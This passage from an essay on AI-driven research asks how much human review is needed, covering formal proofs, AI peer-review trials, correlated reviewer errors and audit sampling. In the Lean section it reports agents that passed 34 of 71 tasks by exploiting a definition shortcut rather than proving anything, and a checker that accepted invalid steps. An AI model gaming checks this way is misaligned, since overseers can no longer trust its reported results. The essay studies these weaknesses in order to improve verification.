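- 50 were technically correct but answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask.
- 13 were correct and answered the intended question.

People therefore graded about 15 candidates for each meaningful answer. Only 5 of the 13 meaningful answers contained apparently new solutions, so people graded 40 candidates for each of those. The experts thought none of the five would have deserved its own research paper.

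Mathematicians who mostly worked in other areas did most of this grading. They first narrowed the candidates to 27, so the specialists examined about two for each meaningful answer. But the specialists had the slowest job of finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. During this search, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five.

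Aletheia's own filter had already saved people a lot of work. If they had graded all 700 answers, they would have graded about 54 for each of the 13 meaningful ones. That assumes the filter rejected no meaningful answers, which people could check only by grading the rejected ones too.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 in 700 as Aletheia's success rate at proving theorems, because the 13 include solutions Aletheia found in the literature and some of the 700 problems were not really open. The figures better indicate how much work it takes to select the meaningful answers. They are also a year old, and agents have since solved far harder problems, so people would probably need to grade fewer than 15 of a current agent's answers for each meaningful one.

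The 50 answers to unintended questions illustrate a more general difficulty. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests models on conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, points out that a misstated conjecture is likely to be easier to resolve than a correctly stated one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 problems are misstated, and an agent solves 60% of those but only 2% of the rest. It will solve 30 misstated problems and 19 correctly stated ones, so most of its correct solutions will be useless even though only 5% of the problems were misstated.

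This doesn't always happen. *OEIS Open* also reports that a person reviewed 44 conjectures that an earlier system had resolved and found none misstated. Most of the trouble with the Erdős problems arose because nobody had given Aletheia the database's conventions for technical terms. Supplying them at the start would have taken far less time than diagnosing dozens of irrelevant answers, so better direction can sometimes reduce the need for review.

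Other projects also limit what people read. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that spends a fixed budget on each problem and flags candidate solutions for people to assess. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe another that mined about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers. Automated grading selected 77 results, but experts reviewed only 15 of them, and one of those later turned out to be already known. The 62 unreviewed results might be just as good, but users can judge them only by their automated grades.

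Selecting results is easier in machine learning. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave a Google system 107 problems from recent conference papers. It beat the published method on 86 of them and wrote a paper about each success. Every problem came with data and a program that could score a proposed method, so people did not have to read the failures. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that nine human reviewers scored 33 of the papers and judged them comparable to accepted papers written by people.

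They also report an average production cost of about $3,800 per problem, which reverses the comparison with their own experiment. A six-hour review costs about $415, a ninth as much. Nam and colleagues could have bought one such review for each of the 86 papers for about $36,000 in total, less than a tenth of what the 107 problems would have cost at that average. The price of reviewers' time is therefore unlikely to be why people left 53 papers unread. Checking does not always cost more than production, even when agents do all the execution.

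A six-hour review would miss some faults, though. An automated audit of 49 of the papers found that the code of 11 did not match the method in the text before a final round of corrections, in which the agents fixed all 11. A human reviewer would have had to read the code to notice these mismatches.

Experts' time can be hard to get even when the problems are fixed in advance and the budget is not the main constraint. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a test in which mathematicians graded AI systems' solutions to ten research problems. The organisers needed several rounds of invitations to recruit 30 referees, three for each problem, and brought them together at Harvard for two days. If all of them attended throughout, the meeting took 60 working days of specialists' time, or six days per problem. Referees could pass a flawed solution with minor revisions and avoid a later round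 of review, but only if they were confident that a competent mathematician could fix it without further checking.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

A mathematical referee does not have to read a formal proof line by line. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. About ten thousand agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it mechanically took another 17 hours, which added less than a fifth to the running time.

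People still had to review a 166-page report, which included confirming that the Lean statement expresses the intended mathematical claim. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that this review was incomplete in late September. An outside estimate is that the run would cost an ordinary customer several million to about ten million dollars. Paying ten specialists to spend a month on the report would cost about $110,000 at the hourly rate above. The difficulty is finding ten people who know the subject well enough and have a month to spare.

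Lean can't confirm that a statement means what its author intended. Gusev and Bernal Neira give an example from kinetic theory, where Lean accepted a theorem about a class of objects that, by mistake, contained only zero. A human reviewer noticed that the theorem was only trivially true. In another project, agents passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks by using a shortcut in a definition instead of writing a real proof. Lean can list every assumption behind a proof, which exposes an agent that has assumed the result, but it doesn't flag a misleading definition.

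Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much people have to read to check ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs take up 379 times as much space as the statements, so a reader who trusts Lean can skip more than 99% of the material. But the statements include 218 definitions that OpenAI's agents or staff wrote instead of taking them from Lean's shared library, and a specialist has to compare each definition with the term's usual meaning.

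One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns how much of a group's structure survives in an algebra built from it. The statement is 223 lines long and includes 22 definitions of its own. Kallel and El Louadi think the right reader could read it in an afternoon, but that someone who knows both the field and Lean would need days to certify it. OpenAI's records list agents as the reviewers.

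Four weeks after publication, people were still arguing about whether the groups in the counterexample met one of the conjecture's conditions. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the Lean statement includes that condition in its standard form. Someone could therefore have settled the matter by confirming the statement's definitions, without reading the proof. Kallel and El Louadi found no public record of a qualified specialist doing so. By contrast, when an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture in May about distances between points, five mathematicians published, on the same day, a version of the proof they had checked themselves.

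Automated proof checking can greatly reduce the work of reviewing a single result, although Kallel and El Louadi conclude that it moves the burden on reviewers without reducing it. Referees worked for years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify it. With automated checking, they could have spent a few days on the definitions instead. The total work can still grow if the number of results rises faster than the time per check falls. If the specialists in a small field can spare 500 hours a year and each statement takes them 24 hours to check, they can confirm about 20 results a year, however many arrive with valid proofs.

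Authors can reduce the work of checking by using definitions that mathematicians have already vetted. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check in this respect because the hypothesis is a short claim about a standard function. Rubinstein could explain within days why its formal statement was the right one.

Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no machine can ever take over this check. Someone would have to write the informal question formally before it could be compared mechanically with a formal statement, and that version would need checking too. The argument is convincing about formal methods, but it does not show that the final judge has to be human. An agent that has read the relevant papers could compare the statement with ordinary mathematical usage, much as a specialist does, though its reliability would have to be tested.

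Confirming a theorem is also much less work than understanding why it is true. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the mathematician Terence Tao argues that the bottleneck in mathematics is moving from finding arguments to verifying them, explaining them and getting the community to accept them. They agree with Tao that reading a checked proof to understand it is valuable, but they call this learning rather than review.

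How much human time a formal proof saves depends on whether people need to understand the proof or only to know that the theorem is true. An engineer who wants to apply the theorem needs to know only what it states and that it is true. A mathematician who wants to adapt the proof's method to another problem must understand the proof or leave the adapting to agents. If a field refuses to build on results that nobody understands, explaining them becomes part of the work of checking, and Lean saves much less time.

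### Code and laboratory results

Programmers have long been able to check software with less reading, because they can write a test once and run it on every later version. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that some teams now have a person review only the changes they consider risky, and rely on tests and agents for the rest. If one change in ten is risky, the same reviewers can handle up to ten times as many changes. This saves time only if the team can recognise the risky changes without reading every change.

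A test can also be wrong, as happened in one of the agents' projects. The agents wrote software to find lower bounds for optimisation problems, and a program to check that each bound was justified. They first reported success on 269 of 289 test problems. Other agents later audited the work and found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. Only 188 of the bounds passed a stricter check, and a new run after repairs certified 203. None of the rejected bounds turned out to be false, but their justifications were invalid. A person who looked only at the original test results would have seen nothing wrong.

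When tests are good, people can concentrate on whether the tests cover what users need. Catalini and colleagues give the example of a program that passes every test of its functions but depends on other software with a hidden security flaw. No test checks for that flaw, so rerunning the existing ones would not reveal it. Checking what the tests cover is similar to checking a Lean statement, but it is harder to finish because a program can fail in ways its specification doesn't cover.

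Laboratory research has a different problem, because its ideas also have to be tested by experiment. Google DeepMind calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders, and the survey of 637 scientists found that the backlog of untested hypotheses is growing. A shortage of reviewers doesn't account for the whole backlog. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents screened more than thirty directions for research in catalysis and proposed eight experimental programmes, but nobody has run the experiments. A reviewer can judge in a few days whether a proposal makes sense, but someone has to make and test the catalyst to learn whether it works.

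Reviewers can still affect how much a laboratory discovers, because they help decide what it tests. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 of the 1,000 compounds that agents propose each month, and one proposal in a hundred works. If it chose at random, it would find a working compound about every ten months. If experts narrowed the proposals to a group in which one in ten worked, it would find about one a month with the same equipment. After that, extra reviewers would add little, and the laboratory would need more equipment to find working compounds faster.

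## Handing review to AI

Premise 4 is that AI cannot take over review, or that institutions will not let it. The first half is false if AI can review as well as people do now, and trials of human reviewers suggest that this is not a very high standard.

### How well people review

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers. They sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, reviewers found 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% overall. Short training courses made little difference.

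Journals use several reviewers partly to make up for this. If three reviewers each found a random 30% of the errors, together they would find about two thirds. In practice they probably find fewer, because reviewers tend to notice the same errors. In all three papers, the error reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

Reviewers also disagree about how good a paper is. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts. Only about a third of the variation in ratings reflected differences between manuscripts. The rest came from reviewers rating the same manuscript differently. At this level of agreement, a journal would need about six reviewers per paper to reach three quarters, the usual threshold for good reliability.

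In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of applications to four Norwegian research funders. Reviewers' stable tendencies, such as harshness or leniency, explained only 3% of the disagreement between them. Most of it depended on the particular application or had no identifiable cause. Some disagreement is useful, because people with different expertise notice different problems.

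All this makes it hard to test AI by comparing its verdicts with a human reviewer's. An AI that judged every paper perfectly would still often disagree with human reviewers, because they misjudge some papers. Testing each part of a reviewer's job separately is more informative. Those parts are writing useful comments, catching errors, judging importance and deciding what to accept.

### Writing a useful review

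*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for AI reviewers. The study used 124 papers that academics had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that arranges feedback on drafts before journal submission. Experts had written 134 reviews of these papers between 2019 and 2026. The service paid them well and told them that good reviews would probably lead to more work. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

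Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two reviews of each paper. For one, it had only the manuscript and the human reviewers' instructions. For the other, it had instructions written for an AI and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5, from a different developer, then compared the AI and human reviews on the topics that mattered for each paper. Former editors of major journals also judged a sample of the pairs, without knowing which review was which.

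The AI reviews beat the human reviews by wide margins on every criterion. They cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often.

An AI judge might rate reviews higher because they are written in an AI's style. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in that style, and they also checked each review's claims against the manuscript. The editors' verdicts are a better safeguard because editors are less likely to share the AI judge's bias, but those verdicts covered only a sample.

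King and Worthington did not measure whether papers improved after revision, or what would happen if a whole field switched to AI reviewers. rapidPeer also asks its reviewers to be comprehensive and helpful, and not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. The study is therefore strong evidence that AI can give authors good feedback, but much weaker evidence that it can decide which results other people should rely on.

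Comparisons that used older models gave more mixed results. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer for each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
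|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Each AI review could contain at most five criticisms, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. The limit may have helped the AI reviewers by encouraging them to leave out weaker points.

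King and Worthington found the opposite result, with fewer incorrect claims in AI reviews than in human ones. They used a newer model, different papers and another way of checking claims, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to progress in AI. Most of the incorrect AI criticisms in the *Nature* study occurred because the models lacked enough knowledge of a subfield's methods, lost track of material spread over long files, or exaggerated minor problems.

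King and Worthington also cite two comparisons from 2026 with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI preferred those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on five of seven criteria.

AI reviews may do better in some comparisons partly because they are longer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that an AI review covered more of the concerns human reviewers raised than another human review did, but that most of this advantage disappeared after adjusting for length.

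#### The trial at AAAI

The largest real trial took place during the AAAI conference's review process, from August to November 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system built on GPT-5 reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The system examined each paper in five stages, ran code to check calculations, searched for related work, and then criticised and revised its own draft review.

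In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. The survey was voluntary and respondents knew which reviews came from AI, so enthusiasm or hostility towards AI could have influenced the ratings.

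The trial did not reduce anyone's reviewing, because the AI reviews were added to at least two human reviews per paper. Some readers complained that the length of the AI reviews made extra work. Only 14% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. About half thought it had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught, and nearly as many thought it had found something a person would have struggled to catch. If both groups are right, adding AI reviews to human ones finds more problems, but replacing the human reviewers would miss some.

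### Catching errors

Several groups have repeated the *BMJ* experiment with AI reviewers. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 faults in papers from AAAI's previous conference, one at a time. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 in recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning.

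| Reviewer | Papers | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| *BMJ* reviewers, 2008 | Medicine | About 30% of major errors |
| GPT-5, single prompt | AI | 43% |
| GPT-5, AAAI's five-stage system | AI | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Astrophysics | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Astrophysics | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Psychology | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | Psychology | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | Machine learning | 81% |

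The best AI reviewers caught at least twice the share of errors that the *BMJ*'s reviewers did. Reviewing a psychology paper with GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents. None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, the newer models that did most of the work in Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment.

However, no human reviewer read the same altered papers, and the score depends on how subtle the errors are. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy to show differences between the models, so Litvak made the errors harder to find. The planted errors may also differ from the ones researchers make. The comparison with people is therefore rough, but the gap is wide enough that AI is probably now better than the average journal reviewer at finding errors in the text of a paper.

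The quality of AI review depends heavily on the system used. Three leading models given identical instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in Zubeldia and colleagues' tests. Two small open models trained specifically to review papers caught almost nothing. A journal that adopted AI review without testing the specific system could easily end up with a worse reviewer than the people it replaced.

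#### Missing information

Together, the systems in Litvak's study caught 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only those that worked. A careful reviewer would have asked about the missing statement.

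Journals can partly solve this with a checklist that makes authors state such things. But a checklist covers only the omissions that somebody anticipated, so it cannot help much when a paper leaves out an experiment that only a specialist would expect to see.

Misrepresented citations were also hard to catch. In astrophysics, most systems caught at most 27% of them. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built to fetch and read the cited papers, caught 47%. A version of Claude that could write and run code caught 91% of numerical errors. Letting a system fetch papers or run code can therefore improve its reviews, at least when an error can be found by checking another document or doing a calculation.

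#### False alarms

A reviewer can catch more errors by raising more objections, but someone then has to work out which objections are right. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper, of which only about seven corresponded to planted errors. Many of the others may have been valid, since the original papers had faults of their own, but Litvak did not check them. An editor who spent five minutes on each comment would need more than four hours per paper, not much less than the six hours people usually spend on a review.

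Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms on unaltered papers and found rates below 10% for most systems. Weaker models do far worse. When *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether published articles contained clear errors, the models answered yes for most of them. One model, Gemma 3 27B, reported clear errors in almost every article, so its verdicts don't help an editor decide which papers to check more closely.

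### Judging importance

AI reviewers have been worse at judging whether a result matters than whether it is correct. The most common complaint about the AAAI reviews was that they failed to assess a paper's novelty, significance and impact. The system caught 76% of planted errors in correctness, but only 45% of those in significance.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas with ratings by Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, all models from 2025. The models' ratings clustered just above the middle of the scale. When nearly all papers get the same score, the scores give a journal little help in choosing which 20 out of 100 to publish.

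Asking AI reviewers to be stricter doesn't necessarily help. *SoundnessBench* (2026) gave 12 leading models 1,099 machine-learning research proposals, without their results, and asked whether the methods were sound. The models were too optimistic when given ordinary instructions and too harsh when given aggressive ones.

These tests treat experts' opinions as the correct answer, but Hesselberg and colleagues cite a literature review which concluded that peer review is, at best, a weak predictor of future research performance. An AI that disagreed with the experts could therefore be right. To find out, someone would have to record AI and human predictions now and compare them in several years with what the research achieved. Until then, the evidence that AI judges importance badly is weaker than the evidence that it catches errors well.

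#### Novelty

Judging a paper's novelty depends partly on searching earlier work. An AI reviewer that does not know the literature may praise an old result as new. *NovBench* (2026) found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, exaggerated papers' contributions and missed some kinds of novelty.

AI reviewers with good search tools can do much better. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a test in which a tool that retrieves earlier work found every exact copy of a planted earlier claim and nearly all paraphrases. It also found about three quarters of the results spread over several papers, and it raised no false alarms. But on a harder test of searching three million papers, older models found less than a tenth of the most difficult targets.

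A search can show that a result has not been published before, but not whether it is worth having. Agents can produce new but trivial results in almost unlimited numbers. If AI reviewers accepted them all, the shortage of human attention would move from reviewers to readers.

### Deciding what to accept

In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS tested how consistent its decisions were by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Kim, Yoon and colleagues report that each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If both committees had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, that figure would have been about 75%. Human decisions are therefore better than chance, but they could be much more consistent.

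An AI could easily be more consistent than human reviewers. That would make decisions fairer in one sense, because acceptance would depend less on who happened to read the paper. But if every journal used the same system and it was wrongly biased against some method, they would all reject papers that used that method. With human reviewers, researchers can submit such a paper to another journal and hope for a different opinion.

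None of the studies so far let AI decide whether to accept a paper. AAAI told its system not to give scores or recommendations, and rapidPeer does not accept or reject papers. The machine-learning conference ICML ran a large randomised experiment in early 2026, but it tested rules on human reviewers' use of AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two policies. One banned AI entirely, and the other allowed reviewers to use it to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper.

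The organisers moved a random 10% of the papers whose authors allowed AI in review to reviewers who were barred from using it. The conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest. Average scores were almost identical, and reviews were about 7% longer when reviewers were allowed to use AI.

This is reassuring about limited assistance, but it is weak evidence about replacing reviewers with AI. Equal acceptance rates do not show that the same papers would have been accepted under both policies. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to a forbidden use, such as asking AI to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The experiment therefore compared more AI use with less, and some of the supposedly human decisions relied on AI's judgement.

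This kind of help could still increase how much people can review. Many reviewers who used AI said it saved them time, although the experiment did not measure how much. If it cut a review from six hours to four, the same people could do 50% more reviews. That would be enough to cover one or two years of growth in submissions at recent rates.

A better test would let AI choose which papers to accept from a random half of a conference's submissions, then count how many results in the accepted papers from each half later held up. The conference would first have to decide who is responsible for the AI's choices.

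### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

A journal that doubts one AI reviewer can cheaply ask nine. The extra opinions are worth much less than they seem if the reviewers have *correlated errors*, meaning that they tend to be wrong about the same papers. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes to which a panel is equivalent:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

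Here n is the number of reviewers and c is the average correlation between their errors. Nine reviewers provide nine votes if c is 0, because their errors are unrelated, and one vote if c is 1, because they always err together. They provide two votes when c is about 0.44.

| Correlation of errors | 3 reviewers | 9 reviewers | Any number of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | At most 5 |
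| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | At most 2.3 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.6 | At most 1.8 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better.

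The task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many examples on which people disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

Better models still tend to make the same errors as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers to a question was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company.

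Adding eight models to this panel, five of them weaker open models, raised it to 3.8 effective votes. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the original three. Effective votes measure only how independent the opinions are, so a few good reviewers that share some errors can still be right more often than a more varied panel that includes bad ones.

#### Why shared errors matter less in a search for faults

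The formula describes reviewers who vote. When reviewers search for errors instead, only one of them has to find each error. In Litvak's study, GPT-5.5 missed 29 of the 100 errors, but all the systems together missed only seven. Their combined comments also include more false alarms, so someone still has to decide which objections are right. Correlated errors are therefore a stronger reason to distrust a panel's verdict than to avoid using several models to search for errors.

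Human reviewers also share blind spots, as the *BMJ* trial suggests, but they seem to vary more. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism in 21% of the pairs of comments compared, and two human reviewers in only 3%. The study also estimated that a second human reviewer on a panel raised 26% of the first one's concerns, and that an AI reviewer in the second human's place raised 27%. One AI reviewer therefore adds about as much variety as another person would, but a panel of only AI reviewers loses much of it.

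The more serious risk is that the AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the AI that did the research, and so miss them. Planting errors in existing papers does not test for this, because the reviewer has no particular reason to make those errors itself. A better test would be to collect real mistakes by automated researchers that people or later experiments had exposed, and measure how many AI reviewers had missed. Checks that bring in outside evidence, such as running the code, reading the cited paper or repeating the experiment, should help most, because they rely less on the model's own beliefs.

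### Preference for AI writing

AI reviewers may also favour papers written by AI. *LLM-REVal* (2025) had human judges compare 15 pairs of papers on similar topics. In each pair, AI reviewers had scored the AI-written paper much higher than the human-written one. The human judges preferred the human-written paper in 57% of cases and the AI-written one in 33%. The sample is small and contains only the most extreme disagreements, so it shows that the bias can occur but not how common it is. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites similar findings, along with a study in which AI reviewers rated identical manuscripts higher when the authors came from prestigious institutions.

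Journals can remove the prestige effect by hiding authors' names, as many already do. They could also have AI rewrite every paper in the same style before review. If nearly all papers came from agents, a preference for AI writing would no longer favour some authors over others, but it could still make reviewers too lenient towards everyone.

Authors can also exploit an AI reviewer's preferences. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that rewording a paper without changing the research can change the reviewer's verdict.

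### Auditing a random sample

People can find out how far to trust AI reviewers without checking every result. In *audit sampling*, they check a random sample of the accepted results to estimate the error rate among all of them.

Suppose AI reviewers accept 100,000 results and people carefully check 300 of them, chosen at random. If 1% of the accepted results were wrong, the chance of finding no error in the sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if people find no error, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The same 300 checks would be enough for a million results, because the total does not affect the calculation as long as it is much larger than the sample.

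Gusev and Bernal Neira assume three days for one of their papers. At that rate, an audit takes 900 working days, or about three and a half years of one person's work. It would cost about $500,000 at the $69 an hour used earlier for reviewers' time.

| Accepted results | Human time to check them all | Human time for an audit | Audit time per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 days | 900 days | 7 hours |
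| 10,000 | 30,000 days | 900 days | 43 minutes |
| 100,000 | 300,000 days | 900 days | 4 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 days | 900 days | 26 seconds |

Human time per accepted result keeps falling as output grows. If audits were enough to make results usable, human review would no longer limit research.

People would have to repeat the audit whenever the models changed, because a new model may make different mistakes. They would also need separate audits for different fields, since AI reviewers could have a low average error rate and still do badly in some fields. If models changed every three months and 100 fields needed audits, the work would take about 1,440 people working full time. Their work would equal roughly 2% of the time that Aczel and colleagues estimate reviewers spent on journal articles in 2020. Finding auditors with the right expertise could be difficult in small fields,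 but the total workload is manageable.

#### What an audit can miss

The calculation assumes that the auditors notice every bad result. If they noticed only 30%, the rate at which *BMJ* reviewers found major errors, finding no bad results in a sample of 300 would show only that the error rate was below about 3.3%. Three days of checking should catch more than an ordinary review. Journals could measure how much more by secretly adding papers with known errors to the sample.

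An audit that finds errors is also less precise. Three bad results in 300 suggest an error rate of 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%. A sample of accepted results cannot show how many good ones the AI reviewers rejected, so people would also have to check some rejected results.

Importance is harder to audit than correctness. Auditors can usually agree that a calculation is wrong, but they may disagree about whether a result was worth publishing, as reviewers do now. An audit could therefore justify letting AI check for errors long before it could justify letting AI decide what matters.

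#### When an error rate of 1% is low enough

Audits work best when each error does limited damage and somebody is likely to notice it soon. If AI reviewers recommend 1,000 compounds for a laboratory to test and ten of the recommendations are bad, the laboratory wastes ten tests. That 1% error rate would be excellent here, and the laboratory would gain almost nothing from having people review each compound first.

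Errors do more damage when results build on one another. If 1% of results are wrong, and a new result depends on 20 earlier ones, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 is wrong. People can reduce this risk by fully checking the results that many others rely on, which they can identify by how often each result is used. This takes far less time than checking everything.

Audits fail when errors are rare but very harmful. Suppose one accepted result in 10,000 contains a mistake about a drug's safety that could kill patients. A set of 100,000 results would include about ten of these mistakes, but an audit of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including one. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, people would have to check about 30,000 results and find no such mistake. At three days each, that would take one person 360 years.

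For research of this kind, people would have to review each dangerous result or rely on another safeguard, such as a clinical trial. Human review would then limit only high-stakes research, provided that people or AI could recognise which results were high-stakes. If a dangerous result looked routine, it would go to the AI reviewers with the rest, and an audit would probably miss it.

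## Handing research decisions to AI

Even with a perfect AI reviewer, somebody else would still have to direct the research, which includes deciding what to study next, and approve the results, which means accepting responsibility for using them. People may keep these jobs because AI does them badly, in which case the human role will shrink as models improve. They may also reserve the jobs for themselves however well AI does them, and then the human role will last until somebody changes that rule.

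### Measuring research taste

*Research taste* is skill at choosing productive questions and approaches. Iyer argues in *Does AI speed up research?* that taste limits how far AI can accelerate research more than any other stage of the work does. Iyer cites Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who thinks taste depends on how many examples someone has seen and how much they learn from each. Part of taste is intuition, such as a sense that an odd result matters, and the rest is knowledge of the field that lets a researcher explain why a hypothesis is plausible.

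If Nanda is right, agents should acquire taste fastest where experiments are short. An agent that can train a small model in ten minutes can test more than 4,000 guesses in a month, whereas someone who chooses targets for new drugs may see only a handful of outcomes in a career. Iyer also points out that it is hard to train AI to choose ideas, because nobody can replay the history of a technology to see where a different choice would have led.

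A funder could measure taste by comparing people's and agents' choices with random ones. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals would succeed, so that ten chosen at random would include one success on average. If a scientist's ten picks include four successes and an agent's include two, the scientist does four times as well as chance and the agent twice as well. The funder would have to fund some of the proposals that neither picked, to learn how often they succeed. Asking experts to rate the agent's picks would be quicker, but the funder would have to assume that the experts have good taste.

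In this example, the agent needs 20 projects to get the four successes that the scientist gets from ten. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents would have cost about $280 per item at pay-per-use prices, so ten extra projects would cost about $2,800. That is a cheap way to make up for poor taste if anyone can recognise a success at once, as with a faster sorting algorithm. But if someone has to spend three days checking each project, the extra ten add 30 working days of review.

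More agents may not make up for poor taste on harder problems. Iyer describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which an agent is like a robot that cheaply picks every apple up to a certain height. A second robot of the same kind can't reach any higher. In March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of skilled human work, but running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth. Agents have since become able to solve much harder problems, at least in mathematics, where they have solved some that people had worked on for decades.

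### Six days on an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents could direct a project once people had chosen the question. They used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data.

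Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on model use, a separate budget for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers as conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the paper on detecting unfamiliar data a 1, both of which mean rejection.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in rented machines. The graders were impressed by the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents went wrong when they had to decide what to do after a disappointing test. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent considered six approaches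 and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of small tests. It had 110 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach, and instead wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

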